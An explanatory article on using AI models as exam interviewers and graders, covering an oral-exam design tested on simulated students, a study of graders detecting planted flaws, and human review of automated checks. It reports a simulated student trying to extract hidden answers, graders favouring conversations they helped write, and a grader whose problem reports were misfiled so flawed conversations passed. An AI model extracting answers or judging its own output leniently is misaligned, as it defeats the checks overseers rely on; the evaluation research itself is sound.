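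Challen and Zilles used GPT-5.2 to examine students, but a tester could use the same design for language systems. The interviewer has no access to the marking scheme, so a student can't coax the answers out of it. A hidden evaluator reads each reply and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The typical exam cost $0.27.

They first tried the exam on 11 simulated students, including one that confidently made things up and one that tried to extract the answers. They invented a topic, the "Korvath Procedure", because a model told to play an ignorant student may reveal knowledge it has of a real topic. They then gave each simulated student only the facts it should know. All 11 received the intended grades. Testers could use the same method to measure how often an ignorant system passes their questions, although ignorance is not the same as shallow pattern-matching.

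### How well AI graders spot faults

The exam worked less well with real students. The live evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, but another model that graded the finished transcripts gave it to only two. When GPT-5.2 itself reread the transcripts, it agreed with the original grades only about a third of the time. The live evaluator had given students too much credit for points that the interviewer's questions had drawn out. Challen and Zilles now plan to base the final grade on a second reading of the whole transcript, which seems wise for tests of machines too.

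In a larger experiment, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 AI models, acting as graders, could find planted flaws in 652 pairs of conversations. The researchers generated both conversations in a pair from the same document and put a single flaw into one reply of one conversation. A grader got credit only if it correctly identified the worse conversation, the faulty reply and the type of flaw.

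They gave each grader a rating R and each pair a difficulty D on the same scale. The chance of a fully correct verdict is

1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(D − R)/400</sup>).

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best grader, had a rating of 1959. When the flaw was failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant, the typical pair had a difficulty of 1525. The formula gives Gemini a 92% chance of judging such a pair correctly. The table shows the same calculation for other graders and flaws.

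| Grader | Invented answer or needless refusal | Muddled answer | Failure to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 94% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94% | 32% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38% | 2% | 1% |

Graders can easily catch an invented answer by checking it against the document. It is harder to catch a system that should have asked for clarification, because its reply may contain nothing false and the grader has to notice that the question had two meanings. Weak graders often labelled such failures "evasion", regardless of the actual flaw.

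The percentages are only a rough guide. Tang and colleagues left out pairs on which all 21 graders were right or all were wrong. Some of the hard pairs may have had unclear labels, since 11 of the 17 the researchers rejected in their own check concerned clarification. The graders also knew that one conversation in each pair was worse, but a tester marking a single conversation doesn't have that information.

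A grader may also favour conversations it helped create. GPT-5.5 ranked second on the original pairs, which it had written and checked. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. A tester should therefore use different models to write the questions and mark the answers. Better instructions may not make up for a weak grader, since none of four rewritten prompts brought Opus 4.7 up to the level of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

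### When a person has to check

Even a grader that notices a fault may not report it usefully. An automatic check on the ordering chatbot that Zhang and colleagues studied passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people found 23 separate defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader had written notes about 114 suspected problems with orders or confirmations. Its form had no category for these, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the grader's scores or notes. The chatbot's makers could have learnt a lot by reading the notes.

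Graders can be too generous or too strict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes graders that identified a student's main error but still gave too many marks. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader that had the official answers to legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and in nearly all the disagreements it rejected answers that people accepted. A tester therefore has to compare the grader with people on the test's own questions before correcting for the grader's bias.

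It helps to have several models mark each transcript separately and quote the words that justify each mark, as *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) recommends. A person should then read every conversation on which the graders disagree and every failure the tester plans to publish. Two people should independently mark faults that develop over several replies, because *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people also had trouble counting how many turns a system took to recover from an error.

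The person also needs to read a random sample of the passes, because a fault that every grader missed looks like a pass. The sample-size arithmetic applies here too. If the person reads 30 passes and finds nothing wrong, nearly 10% of all the passes could still contain a fault.
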